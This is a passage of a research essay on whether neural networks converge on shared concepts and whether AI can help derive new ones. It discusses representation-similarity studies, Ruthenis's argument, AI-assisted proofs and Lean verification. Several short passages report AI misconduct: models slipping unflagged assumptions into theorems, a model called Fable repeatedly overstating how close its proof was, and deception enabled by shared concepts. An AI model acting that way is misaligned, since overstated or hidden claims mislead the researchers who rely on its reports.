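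In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison changed two things at once, since the global measures also depend on distances. They devised a global measure that does not compare distances. For each representation, it joins all 1,024 items into one network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts how many of the 1,023 links the two networks share. After the correction, this score also generally rose with the models' size.

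They then gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between the representations. A link whose length differed by 10% kept 91% of its credit on the most lenient setting, 39% on the next, and almost none on the third. The scores fell to about 85%, 37% and 6% of their original values, and they rose less with model size on stricter settings. These three figures are roughly what you would get if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20%, so the distances are similar but far from identical.

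The new measure is still largely local. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so these links make up more than half the total. As expected from this overlap, the new scores and the nearest-neighbour scores had a correlation of 0.968.

### A thousand items or fifteen million

All these tests used about a thousand items, and with so few, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near. The closest match for a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, in which case image and caption easily agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched much larger collections. With millions of items to choose from, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one vision model and one language model, the scores were:

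| Items searched | Ten nearest neighbours | Single nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The score was stable if the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues concluded that images and text share broad categories but not fine detail.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of a thousand, so scale explains at least part of the fall. This is true, and 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the score expected by chance. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so scale can't explain most of the gap between images and text.

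Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. The trend partly held when they measured ability by how well models predicted ordinary text and common-sense continuations. It did not hold on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than the average of those scores would have.

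Short captions explain only some of the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write longer captions for a standard set of photographs. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. When ranking the distances between all the photographs, vision and language models agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with one another. But the figure was 77–85% among photographs of a single category, which fits poorly with the conclusion that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

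Nearest-neighbour scores can also be low when two networks represent the same information. Suppose both networks record a vehicle's type and the direction it faces, but one gives more weight to type and the other to direction. For a saloon car facing left, the first network's nearest neighbour is a saloon facing right, and the second's is a van facing left. The nearest-neighbour score is zero, even though rescaling converts either representation into the other. The translation theorem for natural latents is about whether such a conversion exists, so low neighbour scores are only weak evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

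### Translation without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested conversion directly. They took a million passages embedded by one text model and a million different passages embedded by another. Since no passage was in both sets, their system, vec2vec, never saw an example of a correct translation. It learned to translate through a shared intermediate space under several constraints:

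- A second network, trained to spot the difference, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

The method can succeed only if the two models' embeddings, viewed as clouds of points, have the same irregular shape. If both clouds were perfectly round, every rotation of one would fit the other equally well, and the method could not identify the right one.

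The table gives the share of translations that were closer to the correct embedding than to any other. There were 8,192 candidates for the Wikipedia passages and medical records, and 800 for the tweets. The system had trained only on questions and passages from Wikipedia.

| From and to | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
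| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because GTE and Stella are built on the same underlying network and their Wikipedia embeddings matched perfectly without translation. For the other three pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched. The success on tweets suggests that the system learned something general about the two spaces, but the results on medical records show that what it learned doesn't extend to every subject.

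Jha and colleagues also translated to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, though all the inputs in this test were text. Only 0–35% of translations into CLIP's space found the right target, and 0–72% of translations out of it did.

The method is fragile. Removing any one of its main constraints reduced GTE-to-GTR accuracy from 91% to zero. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. But the method doesn't need much data. With 50,000 GTE embeddings instead of a million, accuracy was still 81%, although with 10,000 it was only 1%.

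This is the best evidence so far that separately trained networks organise information in the same way, because a translation learned without examples can only use structure that both spaces already have. However, the networks are similar in design and training, since all of them are transformers, the standard design for language models, and all learned from text that people wrote.

### Different solutions to the same task

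Even similar neural networks can learn different concepts. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2015 that the early layers of image-recognition networks were more interchangeable than the later ones, where one would expect to find concepts like "dog". A few years later, other researchers showed that such networks relied heavily on texture where people rely on shape. Wentworth's explanation was that the networks' design favours repeating patterns, such as textures.

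In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which eight plus seven is three. Some networks added the two numbers as angles, while others found the midpoint between the numbers' positions on the clock face and worked out the answer from that. Small changes to a network's design affected which method it learned. Both kinds of network arranged the numbers in a circle, so they converged on the same representation even though they used different procedures.

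Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks matched in function but not in their internal representations. Good performance on the same task is therefore not enough to show that two systems share concepts.

These cases are weaker evidence against the universality hypothesis than they might seem, because most of the networks had one narrow task. Huh and colleagues exclude special-purpose systems from their claim, since such systems may do better with shortcuts, and Wentworth likewise claims convergence only for fairly general abilities. Similar divergence among broadly capable networks would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

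### Shared world or shared data?

In the 2026 essay *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, a writer called Margot accepts that networks are converging but explains it differently. Vision models learn from photographs people thought worth taking, and language models learn from text they thought worth writing. Both contain the concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them. The networks also share a bias toward simple solutions. Margot expects a network trained only on quantum simulations or on the large-scale structure of the universe to form concepts with no counterpart in today's models.

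Margot doubts that training one capable system on all of this data together would produce a single set of concepts. People would still have chosen the instruments and what to record, and physics itself uses different concepts at different scales, which don't always fit together neatly. The difference between scales is a weaker objection than the human choices, because the natural abstraction hypothesis already allows different latents at different scales. It requires only that minds working at the same scale find the same ones.

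Margot also warns of a selection effect. Researchers who compare the insides of vision networks tend to report features they recognise, such as edge detectors, and say less about neurons that respond to an odd mixture, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Mathematics alone almost determines how to detect edges efficiently. There is much less evidence for shared high-level concepts like "dog".

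*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a related point about Huh and colleagues' mathematics. Their idealised networks converge on a measure of how often things occur together in whatever process generates the data. If that process is people posting captioned photographs, the networks converge on the statistics of captioned photographs.

The theory of natural latents supports this objection. If the two observables are an image and its caption, a natural latent over them can contain only information present in both, and a caption includes only what someone chose to mention. Comparing vision models with language models therefore can't detect a natural abstraction that people never put into words, and it may detect human conventions instead. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) looks for agreement with models of human brain recordings, but finding it would not rule out human conventions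 either, because those recordings also come from people.

One reader of Margot's essay offered evidence that the data alone doesn't determine what a network learns. The reader had trained networks on which items occur near each other in a sequence, and the same kind of signal was useful for both text and gene expression. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.902 across categories, against 0.534 for ordinary similarity. Shuffling the text destroyed 95% of the signal. These results show that one way of learning works in two very different domains, but not that two learners in the same domain would form the same concepts.

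A better experiment would vary the world and the recording method separately. Researchers could build a simulated world with known natural latents, as Wentworth proposed in 2021, and choose the sensors, scale and recording locations at random rather than by hand. They would train networks of different designs on recordings made in different ways, then keep the recording methods fixed and change the world's laws. If the networks' concepts stay the same when the recordings change, and change when the laws do, the structure of the world is responsible for the concepts. If the concepts depend mainly on the recording method, Margot is right. The researchers should measure how much uncertainty one network's variables leave about another's, because neighbour scores would not distinguish networks that have different concepts from networks that give the same concepts different weights.

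World models, which predict how actions change an environment, would be good subjects for such an experiment. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has begun to look for convergence among them. The existing results are good evidence that networks trained on human data develop some shared structure, but until someone separates the two explanations, they are weak evidence about minds in general.

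### What convergence would give to AI alignment

According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, if nobody could faithfully translate human concepts into an AI system's own, researchers could not give the system human values, because it could not represent them. It also could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. Researchers could not even make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, unless corrigibility happened to be a natural concept for very alien minds too.

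If people and neural networks share concepts, it at least becomes possible to state these aims. Networks would also be easier to interpret, because what researchers learned about one network's concepts would be more likely to apply to the next.

But a system can understand a concept without caring about it. Two chess players may think about the board in the same terms, such as material and king safety, while each tries to beat the other. A system that understood human concepts well would also be better at deceiving people, because it could better predict what they would notice and believe.

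Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues that the main difficulties lie elsewhere. Even if a powerful system has the concept of human wellbeing, someone still has to design training that makes it want people to be well. The reply is that this training requires shared concepts, because you can't train a system to care about something it can't represent, and you can't check what it cares about if you can't read its concepts. Both points are sound, so success on natural abstractions would remove one obstacle but leave the problem of designing the training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism Wentworth was trying to explain, has doubts about both. He responded that most of their disagreement probably lay in whether machine learning can reliably give a system any intended goal, even when an adequate translation between its concepts and ours exists.

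The cause of convergence also affects how far alignment researchers can rely on it. If concepts come from the structure of the world, they should survive a change in training methods. But if Margot is right that today's networks have human-like concepts because they learn from human data, a system that learned mainly from its own experiments or from simulations could lack them.

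## Can machines help to derive new concepts?

A neural network may share human concepts simply because it learned from human data. Forming concepts that nobody has had before would be a different achievement, and some fields badly need such concepts. For example, alignment researchers still disagree about what an agent is, and interpretability researchers still disagree about what the basic parts of a neural network are.

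In a 2024 essay that won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, Ruthenis argued that a theory of natural abstractions could help automate the search for new concepts. He thought language models could not do this by themselves, because they only reuse concepts people have already worked out. Results from the two years since then make it possible to check parts of this argument.

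### Ruthenis's four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Philosophy, like research in any field without settled concepts, consists in finding a new ontology for some domain.
2. Finding an ontology means going from low-level variables L to high-level variables H that make the low-level ones independent of each other.
3. Applying an H that someone has already found is a different and easier task.
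4. A formal account of abstraction would therefore define success in philosophy and suggest how to search for it.

Physics, economics and psychology have roots in philosophy. In Ruthenis's view, each became a science of its own when someone found concepts that let people study it separately, which is why a physicist needs no training in psychology. Only the problems that nobody has solved are still part of philosophy. He sees the same kind of thinking in the search for a theory of everything, and in start-ups that bet on a kind of product that doesn't exist yet.

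In one of his examples, researchers found a way to split each attention head of a one-layer transformer into two circuits, one that determines which earlier words the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. They had to think about the architecture as a whole even to look for such a split, but people who could never have found it can now study either circuit by itself.

The first premise describes the birth of new sciences well, but not all of philosophy. Johannesson's proof about rival scientific theories, for example, answers a philosophical question using the existing concepts of logic. Ethics fits the premise only with an adjustment. Ruthenis proposes treating people's moral reactions as data and summarising them, so that a dislike of stealing, killing and making people cry becomes "I don't want to hurt people". Someone must first decide whose reactions to include,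 for example whether violent criminals should help determine a society's values. Ruthenis regards this as a choice of data, after which the usual method applies. But much of moral philosophy is an argument about that choice, and summarising the chosen data can't settle it.

For the second premise, Ruthenis gives two equations that a good H should satisfy. Both express mediation and neither requires redundancy, so an "ontology" of trees that listed every fact about every tree would satisfy them. Ruthenis rules out such lists only in words, by asking for a compact ontology. This gap is easy to repair by adding the redundancy condition for natural latents, which rules out such lists mathematically because no single tree determines the whole list.

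A harder problem is that L has to exist before anyone can look for H. Ruthenis says that finding an ontology takes many concrete examples, because you need a representative sample to see which variables are independent of each other. In a field without settled concepts, people may disagree about which samples are representative. A sample of people, companies and chess programs could lead to a very different concept of an agent than a sample of bacteria and thermostats would.

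His evidence for the third premise is that finding a useful new model usually takes a whole field of science, whereas any competent engineer can apply it. He also suspects that finding H requires a search, while moving up and down between known levels is more like evaluating a formula. The two tasks differ, but either can be the harder one. Physicists have had the basic equation for the behaviour of molecules since 1926, yet solving it exactly is still impractical for most molecules. Even calculating the probability of one variable in a known Bayes net is #P-hard in general, and so is calculating abstractions directly.

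Ruthenis adds that new ontologies often depend on one or a few people, such as Shannon, while several people tend to make well-defined discoveries at about the same time. The historical record is mixed, since Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection.

The fourth premise is the most interesting, because it doesn't depend on the other three being exactly right. If people had a reliable test for a good ontology, they could, as Ruthenis hopes, specialise in looking for one, hand parts of the work to others and tell whether they had succeeded.

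### Does disagreement show that an ontology is wrong?

Ruthenis takes continuing disagreement about H as a sign that no proposed H is correct, and gives the rival schools of psychology as an example.

But it is not a reliable sign. Some leading physicists and chemists doubted that atoms existed until the early twentieth century, although the atomic description was right. Agreement is no guarantee either, since phlogiston was once the standard theory among chemists. Apparent rivals can also turn out to be the same theory. In 1925 and 1926 physicists produced two versions of quantum mechanics, one based on matrices and the other on waves. Physicists soon showed that the two were equivalent, as any two natural latents over the same observables are.

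Disagreement among experts is still some evidence that their field lacks the right ontology, as Ruthenis says. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that half of all fields have the right ontology, and that experts disagree in 30% of those fields and in 90% of the others. Learning that a field's experts disagree then raises the probability that it lacks the right ontology from 50% to 75%.

A better test is to measure what each school's concepts leave unexplained. Suppose one school of psychology describes people by a few personality traits. If you know someone's traits and their behaviour at work still helps you predict their behaviour at home, the traits don't mediate between the two, and another school may have found what is missing. You can run this test even if there is only one school.

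### Checking, searching and choosing a domain

A theory of abstraction could help people check a definition they have already proposed, search for candidate definitions, or choose which part of the world needs a new concept. Today's mathematics is much more useful for checking than for the other two.

Suppose someone proposes a definition of "agent" and runs two tests on many systems. The first checks whether a system returns to its course after a push, and the second checks whether it finds a new route when the usual one is blocked. Half of the systems meet the definition, and they pass each test 90% of the time. The rest pass each test 10% of the time. Within each group, the results of the two tests are independent.

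These are the same numbers as for the two temperature sensors. The definition accounts for all 0.320 bits of information that the two results share, although a single result leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a system is an agent. With five independent tests of each kind, that uncertainty falls to 0.043 bits. A definition unrelated to the results, such as "made of metal", would account for none of the shared information, so the errors distinguish a useful definition from a useless one.

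But they do so only for the tests someone chose. If the tests had been whether a system moves and whether it has a nervous system, the best latent would have been something like "animal", which would have excluded every company.

Searching for natural latents is harder, because trying every possible latent works only for tiny tables, and the more practical algorithms either need the joint distribution or don't guarantee that another agent could translate the result. A language model could propose definitions, and researchers could use the conditions for a natural latent to reject the bad ones. Ruthenis thinks people do something similar when they try out many ways of dividing up a subject and discard most of them. He suspects they also have shortcuts, since the search would otherwise be hopeless. The current theory would help researchers discard bad definitions, but it doesn't supply the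 shortcuts.

The mathematics gives almost no guidance on choosing a domain. Half a gear satisfies Ruthenis's proposed criterion, a natural latent other than a constant, as well as a whole gear does. People want a definition of agency because they worry about what powerful AI systems will do, and that reason isn't in the data. A system that was good at philosophy wouldn't necessarily supply the missing judgement. In Ruthenis's example, someone tells an AI system to earn as much money as possible by any means. If its designers built it to follow the surface meaning of commands, it would work out very carefully what the command meant but have no reason to ask whether the command was wise.

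In 2023, Chan and colleagues agreed that it would be valuable far beyond alignment to have a general test for definitions, so that people could evaluate a definition of "agency" or "modularity" much as they evaluate a proof. But they thought such a test unlikely, partly because these concepts seem closer to mathematics than to physical things like trees. They also doubted that a theory of abstraction has to come first, since people can do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, its rigorous foundation.

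Wentworth replied that he probably gave success a higher chance than they did, but didn't think the case for it should be clear to others yet. He thought people would see why abstraction has to come first only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve problems such as defining agency. That may well be how he reached his own view, but it gives others no argument to examine. The main theorems since then concern latents in general, and none defines agency or modularity, so the doubt still stands.

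### Can language models find new ideas?

According to Ruthenis, language models store a vast number of known connections between L and H but cannot derive a new H from a given L. He was very sceptical that they could help with philosophy, except by teaching people existing concepts. He considered having a person steer a model's brainstorming, but had seen no benefit from it.

Ruthenis defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to discover new abstractions in any environment that has them and to use them fluently, so by definition a system that can't do this isn't general. Whether language models can do it is an empirical question. His main evidence that they can't was how bad they were at this sort of research, but they have since become much better at mathematics.

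One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens (fragments of words) of output. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

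The question used existing concepts, namely formulas, algorithms and running times, so by Ruthenis's criteria the model was working within a known ontology. But solving a problem that had eluded specialists for 27 years may require new concepts along the way. The paper's 92 references range from the complexity of tensors to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system from the nineteenth century. This suggests that the model combined existing ideas from distant subjects, which is also how people arrive at many new ones. Natural latents, for example, combine two conditions that information theorists had studied separately in the 1970s.

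Whether other people can use the idea matters more here than whether its ingredients were new. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also gives a faster way to simulate an idealised machine that always guesses correctly. A month after the announcements, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another, simpler refutation. People have evidently been able to learn from the result and build on it, although Anthropic labelled the paper "Human understanding: some parts" when it came out.

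The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows in more detail where the ideas came from. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released it in November 2026. He describes the argument as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems.

Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated root at each solution. A polynomial of degree 100 can have up to 100 different roots, but if each root counts ten times, it can have at most ten different roots. The number of times a root counts depends on how many derivatives are zero there, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

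In a simplified setting, Alpöge was combining two ideas, one of which he calls new and shocking. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining √X theta lifts, each imitating one repetition of a root. If X is a million, the chain has 1,000 lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

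The proof therefore applies an old strategy and a known tool in a way that astonished an expert. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can only follow connections that people have already made. It is consistent with the narrower claim that they don't find new domains or questions by themselves, because Riemann posed the question in 1859 and Alpöge guided Claude to the setting in which the new ideas worked.

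Mathematicians disagree about how significant such results are. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be the "Move 37" of mathematics, after a move by the program AlphaGo in 2016 that looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be excellent. Fortnow was more doubtful in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written about two weeks before the proof appeared. He believed that settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in his field, would require new techniques that AI wouldn't come up with on its own. But he also recalled that in 2022 he had thought AI was far from filling in the details of his proofs, and hadn't imagined that it would soon find proofs itself. Neither of them offers a way to measure how new an idea is.

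### Why a test matters

An earlier project shows how a machine can search for mathematical ideas. According to Anthropic, an employee who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it. A search like this can go through hundreds of bad ideas because checking them against known values takes little compute.

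Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky on what the later proof implies. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for, so its proof makes it harder to suspect, as one could before, that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test.

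If that is right, Ruthenis was too pessimistic about language models, but his case for a formal theory of abstraction is stronger. Models can produce many candidate concepts, so proposing them may no longer be the main obstacle. Researchers lack a test for discarding most of these candidates without arguing about each one. Natural latents provide part of such a test, but only for observables that someone has already chosen.

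### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Any concepts it has therefore come from the rules of chess and its own training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in the program that chess players don't have but could learn.

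They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal states. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They then computed a direction that separated the good lines from the bad ones while involving as few of the network's internal variables as possible. Each candidate had to pass two filters:

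- Teachability: an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet choose the right moves in positions involving the concept, had to learn from examples and then do better in new positions.
- Novelty: the direction had to be easier to reconstruct from the network's internal states in AlphaZero's games than from its states in human games.

Four leading grandmasters then worked through a few dozen puzzles each. They first attempted puzzles unaided, next studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final set than on the first.

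The experiment is encouraging but too small to be conclusive. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. Practice could also account for some of the gain, because the study had no comparison group that solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers.

The study is still good evidence against the idea that machines can have only the concepts people give them. It also bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says in part that any general-purpose mind can learn a natural abstraction from a few examples. The grandmasters apparently learned AlphaZero's concepts this way, without a definition in words. However, Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can't learn. Chess is also an unusually easy domain, because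 its rules specify both the observables (the pieces on the board) and what counts as success.

### A proof its author doesn't yet understand

AI has also contributed to the theory of abstraction, by proving the August 2026 theorem that a good stochastic natural latent implies a comparably good deterministic one. Harwood and Gillen had worked on the problem part time without success. They were frustrated that such a simple statement was so hard to prove, and had guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove it within a year or two.

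Lorell did so a few months later. He spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write formal statements and proofs in Lean. Once a proof compiles in Lean, readers only have to trust the small program at Lean's core and check that the theorem states what its author meant. A person still has to do that second check, because a model may add an assumption that makes the theorem easier to prove without flagging it.

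This case had an unusually good safeguard, because Lorell's proof also established the version of the conjecture that another researcher had written by hand before the announcement. The proof also passed a stricter checker designed to withstand attempts to cheat.

A later extension shows why this care is necessary. A contributor used AI to generalise the theorem to any number of observables, and noticed only after posting the result that it covered weak natural latents. Determining such a latent can require all but one of the observables, whereas the contributor had meant to cover latents that any single observable determines. Lean had correctly certified every step, but the proof was of the wrong theorem. The contributor soon added the intended one.

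Language models did not always succeed. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Fable to prove the conjecture, and it claimed a similar result with a large constant. The researcher didn't trust the claim and asked for a Lean version. Over the next week, the model repeatedly estimated that it needed only a couple more sessions, and by then it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times. The researcher gave up without knowing how much of the argument was correct. Lean made the difference between this result and Lorell's clear, even though both came from models that could produce convincing mathematics.

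Lorell joked that the proof was "not suitable for even impolite human company" and said that he hadn't gone over its internals very carefully. Most of those involved already believed the conjecture because of numerical searches. They also wanted to know why it was true and how to construct the deterministic latent, but they have not yet learned either from the proof.

A reader asked Lorell why the problem had no common-sense proof. Perhaps an intermediate theory that would make the proof short was missing, or perhaps the conjecture itself was unnatural. Lorell didn't know, but he hoped a simpler proof would give some insight. If a theory is missing, it is the new concept researchers need, and a certified answer doesn't supply it, though someone might be able to extract it from the Lean code.

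Fortnow describes the same gap in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a new proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, but he had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. O'Donnell and Kintali began that kind of rewriting for the 3-SAT algorithm within days. Work on the natural latents theorem has so far concentrated on lowering its constant. The researcher who gave up on Fable has promised to spend however long it takes to understand the proof, but only once someone reduces the constant to a small number.
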